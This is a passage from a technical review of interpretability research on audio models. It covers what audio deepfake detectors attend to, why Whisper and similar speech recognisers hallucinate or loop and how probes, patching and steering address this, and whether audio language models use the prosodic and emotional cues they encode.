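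They then selected 100 recordings: 60 that all three detectors had classified correctly with high confidence, 20 that all three had classified incorrectly with high confidence, and 20 near the threshold. Three researchers listened to the recordings, marked the segment with the highest attribution for each detector, and assigned it a type, such as silence, breath, phoneme articulation or codec noise. The work took about 40 hours.

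AASIST's high scores often fell on pauses and background, especially unusually clean silence and abrupt changes in noise. CA-MHFA's scores formed sharp peaks on short speech sounds, such as robotic-sounding phonemes, consonant bursts and "s". SLS's scores were spread out, with peaks at word endings and unnatural cuts, and it also responded to missing frequency bands. Individual recordings can depart from these tendencies. In one fake that all three detected, AASIST's main cue was an "s", CA-MHFA's was an "e", and SLS's was the end of a word and the silence after it.

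The detectors agreed more on two other cues. Natural breathing often pushed their scores strongly towards "genuine", although convincing breaths in a fake could mislead them. Heavy compression, as on some phone connections, made all three classify genuine speech as fake. Combining the three scores lowered the EER only to 3.77%, perhaps because the detectors share this weakness.

The annotators saw the attribution curves and the spectrogram while they listened, which may have influenced what they heard and how they labeled it. The study also describes the patterns without counting them, and it compares only one copy of each detector. Integrated Gradients often gave quite different scores to equally accurate copies of one model, so some of the differences between detectors may come from chance in training or from the method rather than from the detectors' designs.

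### Does masking the cue change the verdict?

Staněk and colleagues tested their interpretations by altering the supposed cues throughout the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set. They masked non-speech by replacing 90% of each non-speech frame's vector with the average vector of genuine silence, and masked loud speech sounds by replacing the highest-energy frames with the average of their nearest unmasked neighbours. They also weakened one frequency band and, separately, reduced the difference between loud and quiet sounds.

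In the table, "fakes passed" is the share of fakes that the detector accepts at its original threshold. The EER uses a new threshold after each change.

| Change | AASIST: EER | AASIST: fakes passed | CA-MHFA: EER | CA-MHFA: fakes passed | SLS: EER | SLS: fakes passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06% | 4.06% | 5.26% | 5.26% | 3.98% | 3.98% |
| Non-speech masked | 5.08% | 99.99% | 5.32% | 5.50% | 4.54% | 47.01% |
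| Loud speech masked | 17.81% | 22.41% | 5.17% | 5.12% | 4.03% | 5.64% |
| 1,000–1,600 Hz weakened | 4.53% | 3.97% | 5.55% | 4.83% | 4.53% | 4.30% |
| Loudness range reduced | 6.78% | 4.61% | 7.67% | 3.86% | 7.32% | 4.18% |

When non-speech was masked, AASIST accepted nearly every fake. Staněk and colleagues regard this as direct validation of their interpretation, but the detector's EER rose only to 5.08%. The scores of fake and genuine recordings both fell, so with a new threshold AASIST would work almost as well as before. Non-speech frames strongly affect the level of its score, but most of the information that separates fakes from genuine speech remained after masking. That information may be in the speech frames, whose vectors also carry context from nearby pauses, or in the 10% of each original vector that masking left in place.

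The result for loud speech sounds is harder to reconcile with the labels. CA-MHFA, the supposed phoneme detector, was unaffected, while the EER of AASIST, the supposed background detector, more than quadrupled. The researchers suggest that AASIST treats the smoothed frames as a sign of fake speech. If so, it should mainly have flagged more genuine speech, but the larger change was that it accepted more fakes. CA-MHFA may have been unaffected because the loudest frames are mostly vowels, so the masking missed the "s" sounds and consonant bursts that the annotators had marked. Masking those sounds specifically would be a better test, as would a comparison with masking the same number of random frames.

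The finding about compression is better supported. Reducing the loudness range, which imitates one effect of heavy compression, raised the share of genuine recordings flagged as fake to between 8.4% and 11.9%. The share of fakes accepted as genuine changed little.

### Other methods and larger collections

The choice of explanation method can reverse the conclusion about what a detector responds to. *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) applied four methods to one detector that combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST. For the same genuine recording, DeepSHAP highlighted mostly non-speech, while GradientSHAP highlighted speech. The methods still disagreed when the researchers averaged the scores over the whole ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set.

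No attribution method did best on every faithfulness test. Replacing the highest-scoring moments with noise did the most damage for GradientSHAP, which normally suggests that a method has found what the detector relies on. But on recordings that mix genuine and synthetic passages, GradientSHAP was the only method that scored the genuine passages higher than the synthetic ones. Grinberg and colleagues chose their own method, GATR, which combines attention weights with gradients and did best on most measures.

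They then used GATR to check claims that earlier work had based on small samples. One claim, based on at most 100 recordings per type of fake, was that the artefacts may lie in vowels. For fakes in ASVspoof 2019, unstressed vowels did score highest, with consonants second among the speech sounds. For fakes in In-the-Wild, all kinds of vowel scored about equally and consonants scored lowest. Quiet speech, which includes the beginnings of words, scored highest for fakes in ASVspoof 2019 and lowest for those in In-the-Wild. Results from the two collections were similar only for genuine recordings, where non-speech scored highest overall and quiet speech scored higher than louder speech. The 100 annotated recordings from ASVspoof 5 are also a small sample from one collection, so results from them may not hold elsewhere. The masking test covered many more recordings, but they came from the same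 collection.

A detector's cues also vary with the generator. Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, aligned GradCAM scores with phonemes across the 680,774 recordings of the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set. Non-speech received about 21% of the attribution towards "fake" for one generator and 8% for another, although their detector caught both about equally well. GradCAM scores don't establish causes, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, but the variation makes it risky to describe a detector simply as "responding to silence".

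### An explanation can change while the verdict stays the same

Heatmaps can also be deliberately manipulated. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) found that small changes to a recording can substantially alter its heatmap without changing the detector's classification. They tested three detectors of AI-generated songs with 100 recordings and two explanation methods. The altered recordings were close to the originals on automatic measures, but the study did not include listeners, and nobody has shown the same effect for the speech detectors discussed here.

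The heatmap of an altered recording could still be faithful, because a network can reach the same verdict in a different way. But anyone who supplies a recording may want its heatmap to look a certain way, so a plausible heatmap does not independently confirm the verdict. An examiner needs other evidence, such as where the recording came from and whether removing the highlighted part changes the score.

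### Detectors built from named artefacts

Instead of explaining a finished detector, researchers can build one whose score consists of readable parts. Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, trained five small networks, called experts, to detect one artefact each. Every expert learned from genuine speech and copies of it with a simulated version of its artefact, such as jumps in pitch or an over-smoothed spectrum. A calibration step converts an expert's output into a log-likelihood ratio:

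ℓ = log [p(evidence | fake) / p(evidence | genuine)]

A value of 0 favours neither side, and a positive value supports "fake". The detector adds the five values, which is strictly correct only if the experts' evidence is independent within each class. The table shows average values on ASVspoof 2019 for genuine speech and for speech from two generators, with sums calculated from the published averages.

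| Expert | Genuine speech | Neural network with Vocaine | Tacotron 2 with WaveRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch jumps | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Over-smoothed spectrum | −0.10 | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| Degraded phase | −0.39 | 1.03 | 0.06 |
| Energy drops | −0.49 | 1.25 | −0.28 |
| Tonal artefacts | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| **Sum** | **−1.07** | **2.59** | **−0.48** |
| Silence length (added later) | −0.19 | 0.91 | 2.27 |

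For the Vocaine generator, the sum corresponds to evidence of about 13 to 1 for "fake", and a user can see that it comes mainly from phase and energy. For Tacotron 2 with WaveRNN, the five experts lean slightly towards "genuine". Negroni and colleagues then added a sixth expert that measures only the lengths of silences. The overall EER fell from 19.76% to about 12%, and the new expert gave strong evidence that the Tacotron 2 with WaveRNN speech was fake. The source of the improvement was visible, as it would not have been in an ordinary detector, so the researchers could identify it as a shortcut and remove it without retraining the other experts.

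The main drawback is lower accuracy. On the same collection, with silence removed from training and test recordings, Elabid and Arar reached an EER of about 5.8% with a small classifier on one WavLM layer. The comparison is rough because their test also included converted voices, but the silence shortcut can't explain the whole gap. The experts also detect only artefacts that someone has thought to look for, and some of these are disappearing from newer generators. On SpoofCeleb, a more recent collection, the expert for over-smoothing gave genuine speech a higher average score (0.31) than fake speech (0.24).

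Other designs lose less accuracy but provide less explanation. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) combines several visible component scores and reaches an equal error rate of 8.43%, compared with 6.71% for a plain WavLM detector on the same recordings. One component measures similarity to stored examples, but none identifies an artefact.

Chhibber, Mishra and Kinnunen (2026), in *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection*, keep a large speech encoder and divide the decision by phone:

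P(fake) = Σ wᵢ P(fake | phone i)

Here wᵢ is the weight of phone i in the recording. If vowels have a weight of 0.6 and a probability of 0.2, and consonants have 0.4 and 0.9, the result is 0.12 + 0.36 = 0.48, and consonants contribute three quarters of it. In three collections, stops such as "t", fricatives such as "s", and nasals such as "m" ranked above vowels. In ASVspoof 2019, separate detectors each trained on one group of phones gave the same order, so these sounds carry more information about whether speech is fake, at least in that collection.

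However, the breakdown is no finer than the phone. The encoder's vectors mix in sound from neighbouring frames, so the evidence listed under "s" may partly come from the vowel or pause beside it. The formula also doesn't show what made that "s" seem fake.

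## Why do speech recognisers invent text, and can internal signals catch it?

In speech recognition, a hallucination is fluent text that does not correspond to anything said in the audio. It can look just like a correct transcript. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026), Whisper transcribed the sound of a rooster as "i'm the best" and a jackhammer as "thank you".

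### Text over noise and text that never stops

In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) distinguishes two failures. The first is writing text for audio that contains no speech. Whisper's large-v3 model wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise, and at least a punctuation mark for all of them. The second is repeating a word or phrase, sometimes hundreds of times. Zolkepli measured this on 1,440 clips of a short unit repeated a known number of times. In 95% of the clips, large-v3 wrote no more repeats than the clip contained. Turbo, a faster version with four decoder layers instead of 32, wrote at least 18 times too many in the worst 5%.

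Zolkepli traces both failures to the decoder. When the sound provides little evidence, the decoder's text depends mostly on which words usually follow each other. EllenaR (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, showed this in the smallest Whisper model by giving the decoder one word and the encoder's output for silence. The most likely next words formed common pairs with the given word. EllenaR also replaced the encoder's vectors for the first second of a recording with vectors for silence. The first two words disappeared from the transcript and the rest stayed the same, so each word normally depends on a short stretch of audio.

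Training probably makes the problem worse. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) point out that Whisper learned from internet recordings, in which silence, noise or music may come with arbitrary text. Whisper often invents phrases such as "Thank you for watching".

Comparisons between recognisers also link repetition to the decoder. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of the audio in speech recordings and examined the words each system inserted. Loops accounted for 86% of the insertions by a small Whisper model and 35% of those by large-v3, but less than 2% for wav2vec 2.0 without a language model. A powerful language model does not always loop, though. The share was only 3% for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 49% to 57% for Granite-Speech, which compresses the audio heavily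 before passing it to its language model. Loops therefore seem more likely when a text decoder receives little detail about the sound, although these systems also differ in other ways.

### Decoding from an unfinished layer

To see where a word comes from, researchers can look at the model's prediction before the last layer. At each step, Whisper multiplies the final decoder vector r by a matrix E, which gives one score (a logit) for every word piece in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector from an earlier layer l:

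z_l = E r_l

If layer l were the last, the model's top prediction would be the piece with the highest score in z_l. In an invented example, "rice" scores 2.1 and "lice" 1.8 at layer 20, but "rice" scores 3.0 and "lice" 5.2 at layer 25, so layers 21 to 25 have changed the top prediction from "rice" to "lice".

Glazer and colleagues applied the logit lens to 600 recordings in six languages. In both Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, the probability of the token the model finally chose stayed low until about layer 20, then rose sharply. Earlier layers may still hold the answer in a form that the logit lens can't decode. Because the recordings were ordinary ones, the results can't show whether invented words follow the same pattern.

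Their encoder lens does something similar for the sound. It skips the remaining encoder layers and passes the vectors h_l from layer l directly to the decoder, after the encoder's usual final normalisation:

text_l = Decoder(Norm(h_l))

When Whisper's decoder was given the output of early encoder layers, it mostly produced nothing or isolated punctuation. With layers 20 to 27, it sometimes produced a fluent sentence that began correctly and then departed from the audio. For example, a recording that starts "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". Repetitive loops appeared from layer 27 and were most common around layer 30, in about 60% of samples. The last two layers produced normal transcripts.

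With its earlier layers, Qwen2-Audio instead produced "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever their language. Glazer and colleagues suspect that the model memorised the sentence from a collection of acted emotional speech.

The decoder was never trained on vectors that the encoder had not finished processing, so its output may reflect how it handles unfamiliar input more than what the layer represents. But the experiment shows that unsuitable encoder output is enough to make an unchanged decoder produce both fluent invented text and repetitive loops.

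### Can a probe recognise a bad transcript?

If activations differ when a transcript is wrong, a probe could flag the error without knowing the correct text. Glazer and colleagues tested this on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They selected 150 recordings that the model had transcribed perfectly and the 200 with the highest word error rates. They then trained linear probes on the decoder's vector at the end-of-text marker. The best probe was right 93.4% of the time for Whisper and 70.2% for Qwen2-Audio. On Common Voice, a more varied collection, the figures were 88.1% and 83.6%.

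This test is easier than real monitoring would be, because it leaves out all transcripts of middling quality. Ordinary mishearing can also cause a high word error rate, so the probe may have detected that instead of invented text. The test set had about a hundred recordings, which gives the 93.4% a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way. The probe also works only after the transcript is complete, so it can't prevent the error.

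Another probe separated speech from non-speech perfectly at decoder layers 10 to 28, even though Whisper tends to transcribe the non-speech recordings as coherent words. But the speech and non-speech came from different collections, which may differ in more than the presence of a voice. The probe also read the vector after Whisper had finished writing, so it may have detected the invented phrase rather than the sound. The result is therefore only tentative evidence that information about the sound can be decodable without determining the output.

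Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, ran a more realistic test with recordings of conference calls. Human annotators had marked 858 of Whisper's 3,611 transcripts as containing hallucinations, and the rest included both good transcripts and ones with ordinary errors. The best linear probes, in the middle layers, reached an AUC of about 0.82. That is much weaker than 93.4% accuracy, probably in part because this test did not exclude the intermediate cases that are hard to classify.

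Jasiński and colleagues then trained a small recurrent network on the decoder's vectors for the whole transcript and compared it with detectors that use the text.

| Detector | Needs the correct transcript? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text measures | Yes | 0.63 |
| Text measures | No | 0.38 |
| Prompted language model | Yes | 0.59 |
| Prompted language model | No | 0.33 |
| Whisper's own confidence values | No | 0.24 |
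| Decoder vectors | No | 0.62 |
| Text measures and decoder vectors | Yes | 0.68 |

Decoder vectors performed about as well as text measures that use the correct transcript. The combined detector scored highest, but it also needs the correct transcript, which isn't available in live use. Without the transcript, the detector using decoder vectors was far better than the others. Even so, 42% of its alarms were false and it missed a third of the hallucinations. Most of the hallucinations that every kind of detector missed were single short words, such as "was".

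Attention weights offer another signal. Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, studied Qwen2-Audio and another audio language model, Voxtral-3B. Some attention heads move along the recording as the text progresses. In one hallucinated transcript, such a head instead kept returning to the beginning of the audio. One of their four measures is the share of a head's attention that goes to the audio rather than to the text already written:

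audio ratio = A_audio / (A_audio + A_text)

An attention head that gives a total weight of 0.3 to the audio and 0.1 to the earlier text has a ratio of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Waldendorf and colleagues averaged such measures over the transcript and trained a linear classifier on them. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about equal to the share of hallucinations in the data for a random one. On parliamentary speeches, the best score for Qwen2-Audio rose from 0.49 with simple uncertainty measures to 0.58 with the classifier, and the best score for Voxtral rose from 0.44 to 0.67.

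The advantage disappeared on noisy telephone calls. The Qwen2-Audio detector that combined all four measures flagged 76% of the transcripts, although only about 21% were labelled as hallucinated. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's own text was, scored 0.69 against the detector's 0.61. Waldendorf and colleagues assigned the labels automatically, using a rule that had found only 44% of the hallucinations in a sample checked by people.

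All these detectors need a finished transcript. *NPUsper* (2026), a system that runs Whisper on mobile devices, instead checks the last decoder layer's attention to the audio during transcription. It stops generating text if the attention moves backwards in time, so it can't catch invented text while the attention keeps moving forward.

Loops are visible in the text itself, so a system can catch them without internal signals. *CAST* (2026), a captioning system for television, looks for phrases that repeat at least six times in a row, so that a speaker who says "no no no" doesn't trigger it. The repetition must also meet another condition, such as making up at least 70% of the words. The system then transcribes flagged passages again with more randomness. The rule flagged 55 of 9,001 segments.

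### Breaking loops and restoring words

Activation patching can replace a component's activation on a problem recording, a, partly or fully with its activation on a reference recording, a_ref:

a′ = (1 − α)a + αa_ref

If α is 1, the replacement is complete. Ablation instead sets the activation to zero.

Glazer and colleagues used both methods on 102 English and Japanese recordings that tend to make Whisper loop. In each decoder layer, they changed one of three components: the cross-attention, which brings in information from the audio; the self-attention, which brings in information from the text so far; or the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Patching the cross-attention of layer 23 with activations from a clean recording resolved 76% of the loops, and patching that of layer 18 resolved a further 13%. Changing the self-attention or the feed-forward part had no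 measurable effect.

Glazer and colleagues suppressed repetition by 78.1% when they targeted only one of the 640 cross-attention heads, head 13 in layer 18. If this figure is also a share of all the recordings, many of the same loops must have been resolved by intervening at layer 23, so many loops can be broken in either place. The paper does not report how accurate the repaired transcripts were, or how the same change affects the transcription of ordinary speech.

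They suggest that a loop starts when the decoder's link to the audio breaks down, and that self-attention then keeps it going. In a looping example, the output of cross-attention in layer 18 began strong and then declined, while the output of self-attention stayed high. But if self-attention sustains the loop, disrupting it should have helped too, and it didn't. This may be because they changed one layer at a time, leaving self-attention in the other 31 intact.

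They also studied a subtler error, in which a plausible word replaces the spoken one. For instance, a synthetic voice says "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of 700 such sentences, and Qwen2-Audio in 251. Patching with activations from white noise often restored the spoken word:

| Where they patched | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
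|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 85.0% | 68.1% |
| Decoder | 82.4% | 58.6% |
| Either | 88.9% | 70.1% |

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder already contains expectations based on context, which can override the sound. The result is some evidence for this, because adding noise to an encoder that represented only sound should make recognition worse. But patching the decoder worked almost as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the error starts in the encoder.

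The percentages may also overstate the effect. Glazer and colleagues tried patches across many components and appear to count a word as restored if any patch succeeded. When two words have nearly equal scores, some patches will change which one Whisper picks just by chance. A good control would apply the same patches to the 547 sentences that Whisper transcribed correctly and count how many transcripts became wrong.

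### Making Whisper quiet when nobody speaks

Several remedies for text over noise use steering. Aparin and colleagues averaged Whisper's encoder activations over noise clips that did not lead to hallucinations, did the same for clips that did, and subtracted:

v = average(no hallucination) − average(hallucination)

h′ = h + αv

They also steered the features of a sparse autoencoder. A classifier first identifies the features that best predict hallucination. The researchers then lower the features that promote it, raise those that oppose it, and convert the result back into an ordinary activation:

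f′ = f + αs ⊙ f̄

Here f contains the feature strengths and f̄ their averages. The entries of s are −1 for features to lower, +1 for features to raise and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

*AudioSAE* used an earlier version of this method, steering 100 features in a small Whisper model. This reduced false speech detections on noise from 37% to 11% but raised the word error rate on clean speech from 5.1% to 5.5%. Steering three times as strongly nearly eliminated false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

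However, *AudioSAE* counted a false detection whenever Whisper's estimated probability that a clip contained no speech was below 0.5. The classifier that selected the features had learned to predict the same probability. The result shows that steering can change this estimate, but the study did not measure how much invented text steering removes.

Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, modified the decoder instead. Each of its 32 layers has 20 self-attention heads, and they switched off the same-numbered head in every layer, one number at a time. They tested this on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short clips of city noise. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together reduced the share of clips for which the model produced any text from 99.97% to 24.10%. They then switched these heads back on and trained only those heads on 105 hours of noise with empty transcripts, which lowered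 the share to 15.51%.

Wang and colleagues say these three heads account for over 75% of the hallucinations, but the heads' effects can't simply be added together. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more hallucinations than switching off head 1 alone. They also describe 12 other heads as robust because hallucinations increased without them. But only about three clips had no text to begin with, so hallucinations could increase only slightly.

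Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala removed directions from the decoder rather than adding one. They compared decoder activations for noise clips that did and did not produce text, and found the four directions along which the two groups differed most at layer 28. With these directions as the rows of a matrix B, the change is

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

In the gated version, they apply this only if Whisper's initial no-speech probability is at least 0.05, which spares most clear speech.

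The table compares the remedies for Whisper large-v3. The hallucination rates are for UrbanSound8K, and the word error rates are for LibriSpeech's clean and harder test recordings.

| Remedy | Hallucination rate | WER, clean | WER, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Any text counts* | | | |
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Three heads retrained (Calm-Whisper) | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
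| *Whisper's internal scores decide* | | | |
| None | 95.98% | 2.11% | 4.02% |
| Plain steering | 90.21% | 4.11% | 6.73% |
| SAE steering, layer 32 | 30.68% | 2.38% | 4.87% |
| SAE steering, layers 26 and 32 | 19.88% | 3.70% | 7.58% |
| *Text left after the no-speech filter counts* | | | |
| None | 76.08% | 4.06% | 5.87% |
| Directions removed, gated | 2.74% | 6.17% | 6.57% |
| Directions removed from all inputs | 0.87% | 12.95% | 13.13% |

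Rates from different groups in the table are not directly comparable. Aparin and colleagues place their 19.88% beside Calm-Whisper's 15.51%, but they count a clip as hallucinated if the no-speech probability is below 0.6 or the average log-probability of the text is above −1, without examining the text itself. A steered model could therefore write something on more than 19.88% of the clips. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala look for text, but only after discarding clips with a no-speech probability above 0.6.

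Of the remedies in the table, Calm-Whisper best combines fewer hallucinations with little harm to English recognition. SAE steering needs no retraining of Whisper, but it does much more damage to Chinese recognition. Steering at layers 26 and 32 raised the character error rate (like word error rate, but counted in characters) from 9.29% to 59.92% on one Chinese collection and from 10.54% to 66.24% on another.

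Part of this damage comes from the sparse autoencoder itself. Passing activations through it without steering raised the Chinese error rates to about 19% and 21% on average across layers. Aparin and colleagues suggest this happened because the autoencoder's training data contained no Chinese speech. The results for Calm-Whisper and for removing directions cover only English speech, so these methods' effects on Chinese are unknown.

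A simpler remedy is to remove stretches without speech before Whisper receives the audio. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested this with WhisperX, which uses a separate voice activity detector. Its hallucination rate, averaged over three noise collections, was 5.24%, compared with 4.09% for their gated method. On LibriSpeech, WhisperX had lower word error rates than the gated method, at 2.67% on the clean recordings and 4.74% on the difficult ones. It also rejected no recordings, while the gated method wrongly rejected 2.86% of the clean ones and 1.40% of the difficult ones. So far, changing Whisper's activations has reduced hallucinations only slightly more than an external filter, and has transcribed speech less accurately.

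### Quiet is not the same as accurate

A model that never outputs text would not hallucinate on noise. Wang and colleagues came close to this when they trained the whole decoder on noise with empty transcripts. Hallucinations fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate on speech rose to 100%.

Zolkepli found a less extreme case in a Malay version of Whisper turbo whose training included non-speech audio. The Malay model wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original turbo. But when a synthetic voice spoke one of the phrases that Whisper often invents, the Malay model transcribed it correctly only 41.1% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the original. Zolkepli concludes that the model had become less likely to write text at all, rather than better at detecting silence. Tests on LibriSpeech could miss this problem because its recordings contain continuous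 reading, not a short "thank you" between pauses.

Zolkepli therefore trained large-v3 on noise with empty transcripts and on synthetic speech containing the commonly invented phrases. Across 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included this speech, adding it improved recovery of real phrases in 32 pairs and reduced invented words on real voice-free recordings in 31. The best model recovered 82.7% of the phrases, up from 69.8%, and wrote words for 47.8% of the voice-free recordings, down from 99.9%. On the 42 clips of room noise, the share with words fell from 61.9% to 2.4% (one clip).

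This training also raised the average character error rate over 58 languages from 30.5% to 39.8%. The test phrases used the same kind of synthetic voices as the training data, so recovery may be lower with real speakers.

### Does an effective intervention show the cause?

If changing an activation changes the output, that doesn't prove the activation caused the original failure. Researchers have greatly reduced the text that recognisers invent over noise by changing the last encoder layer, three groups of decoder heads, or four directions in decoder layer 28. These can't each be the sole source of the invented text. Information passes through all of them on the way to the transcript, so changing any one could block an error that began elsewhere.

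Aparin and colleagues take the success of encoder steering as a sign that hallucinations are already reflected in how the encoder represents noise, and not only in how the decoder generates text. Their classifiers support this, as they predicted hallucinations from encoder activations better than chance. But some kinds of noise lead to invented text more often than others, and the encoder may simply represent the kind of noise. The decoder could still turn that information into words.

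An intervention can also suppress hallucinations by making all text less likely. When Aparin and colleagues steered the first encoder layer of the small model, the hallucination rate on UrbanSound8K fell to zero, but the word error rate on clean English speech was 123.95%. This result doesn't show that hallucinations originate in that layer. The milder interventions are more selective, but they also need to be compared with steering random features or directions at the same strength.

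Researchers would have stronger evidence if they could produce the failure as well as remove it. If head 13 in layer 18 causes loops, copying its activations from a looping run into a normal one should start a loop. The encoder lens comes closest to this test, because giving the decoder output from intermediate encoder layers does induce loops. But it replaces everything the decoder receives about the sound, so it can't show whether a particular head causes them.

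The location of a failure in one model may not apply to another. Layers 18 and 23 matter for repetition in large-v3, but turbo has only four decoder layers. Turbo loops far more on Zolkepli's test, yet it looped on only 17.2% of the clips that made large-v3 loop. The particular layers and heads that Glazer and colleagues found can't explain loops in both models, though a weak link between the decoder and the audio could.

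## Do audio language models use what they hear?

Glazer and colleagues' probe read the speaker's gender from Whisper's encoder with 94.6% accuracy. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2-Audio, which has a Whisper encoder, to state the speaker's gender, and it answered correctly 86.2% of the time. The recordings and the exact encoders differ, so the gap is only weak evidence that information is lost between the encoder and the answer.

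*Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) took both measurements on the same recordings and found a much larger gap. A probe on Qwen2-Audio's encoder correctly identified the speaking style, out of seven, 82% of the time. When asked to describe the tone, the model was right 19.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

Suppose someone says "He is on the lilo?" with rising pitch, and the model classifies it as a statement. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged distinguish three possible causes. The cue may be lost, so that the vectors the projector passes on no longer encode the rise in pitch. The language model may misinterpret the cue, so that its activations represent a statement. Or the cue may go unused, so that the model answers "statement" even though its activations represent a question. A better encoder would help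 only when the cue is lost.

Peng and Nuchged tested four audio language models on recordings in which the delivery changes but the words stay the same or nearly the same. One collection contains 430 readings of three sentence pairs, each spoken as a question and as a statement. In the other two, CREMA-D and VESUS, actors say the same sentences in a happy, sad, angry or neutral voice. DeSTA2.5-Audio had CREMA-D in its training data, so they excluded that combination and tested the remaining eleven pairs of model and collection.

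They made three measurements for each pair. Linear probes on the encoder and projector test whether the cue reaches the language model. The logit lens, applied where the answer begins, tests whether the activations favour the right answer words, such as "question" over "statement". The third measurement places the model's answers on a scale. The bottom of the scale is the model's score when it receives only a written transcript, and the top is its score when the transcript comes with a note such as "(asking a question)" or "(with anger)". The share of this range that the model covers when it receives the audio is

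recovery = (audio − transcript only) / (transcript with note − transcript only)

For questions, the score is the share of questions that the model calls questions. For emotions, it is the share of recordings named correctly, averaged over the four emotions. On ESD, an additional collection of acted speech, Audio-Flamingo-3 scored 0.207 with the transcript, 0.680 with the audio and 0.991 with the note:

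(0.680 − 0.207) / (0.991 − 0.207) = 0.473 / 0.784 = 60%

For Qwen2.5-Omni, the same calculation gives (0.371 − 0.159) / (0.970 − 0.159), or 26%. The logit lens separated the emotions well in Audio-Flamingo-3 (AUC 0.90) but poorly in Qwen2.5-Omni (0.63). Peng and Nuchged therefore conclude that Audio-Flamingo-3 underuses a cue it represents and that Qwen2.5-Omni partly misreads the cue.

The table gives the recovery for the eleven main pairs. An asterisk marks a weak internal signal, with an AUC of 0.63 or less.

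| Collection | Qwen2.5-Omni | Phi-4-multimodal | Audio-Flamingo-3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and statements | 36% | 31% | 30% | 0% |
| CREMA-D | 48% | 23%* | 92% | – |
| VESUS | 24%* | 16%* | 43% | 59% |

Eight pairs have a strong internal signal, with an AUC of at least 0.81. Audio-Flamingo-3 uses nearly all of this signal on CREMA-D, and in six other pairs the model uses part of it. In the remaining pair, DeSTA2.5-Audio does not use the signal. It called every recording a statement, although a probe could perfectly separate its activations for questions and statements.

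The evidence for underuse is weaker for questions than for emotions, because the three other models hold little linearly decodable information about questions. The top of the scale is also set high, because a written note removes all doubt about the emotion, whereas an actor's voice may be ambiguous even to a listener.

### Why pushing an answer does not correct it

To test whether the internal signal can affect the answer, Peng and Nuchged steered the models along the difference between the two classes' average activations, with strength α. They steered at the answer position, in the layer where the logit lens worked best. The answer scores moved in the expected direction in all eighteen combinations of model and two-way choice that they tested. When they steered Qwen2.5-Omni towards "angry" on CREMA-D, the share of angry recordings it recognised rose from 37% to 76% at α = 1 and to 100%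 at α = 2.

But a model that always answers "angry" also recognises 100% of angry recordings. The intervention adds the same vector for every recording, so it supplies no information about the speaker. Suppose a model answers "angry" when a score is above 0, and angry recordings score −1 while neutral ones score −3, so it calls them all neutral. Adding 2 to every score makes all the answers correct, and adding 4 makes the model call everything angry. The recognition rate for angry recordings is 100% in both cases. If the scores of angry and neutral recordings overlapped, no constant could separate them.

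Peng and Nuchged acknowledge this, and report that strong steering also switched the classification of some recordings of the other class. Patching has a similar limitation. When Peng and Nuchged copied in the answer-position activation from a recording of the opposite class, the scores moved towards that class in all 36 comparisons. This shows that later layers respond to the activation, but the researcher has to know which class to copy from.

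They also found that changing only 33 to 102 of a model's tens of thousands of sparse autoencoder features was enough to push its answer to the chosen class in 17 of the 18 combinations. On CREMA-D, some of these features correlated with loudness (0.51 to 0.73) in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio-Flamingo-3.

### A biased choice or an unread signal?

Information can be "represented but unused" in two ways. The model may compute useful scores for the possible answers but favour one answer regardless of the sound, or the information may be in the activations without affecting those scores. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measured the two separately for five models on CREMA-D and VESUS.

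They compared the model's answer with those of two linear classifiers trained on other speakers. One classifier received only the model's scores for the four emotion options, and the other received the whole vector from which the model computes those scores. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model and collection | Model's answer | Classifier on the four scores | Classifier on the whole vector |
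|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3, CREMA-D | 90.6% | 94.3% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 70.3% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, CREMA-D | 52.7% | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, VESUS | 35.9% | 43.0% | 62.9% |
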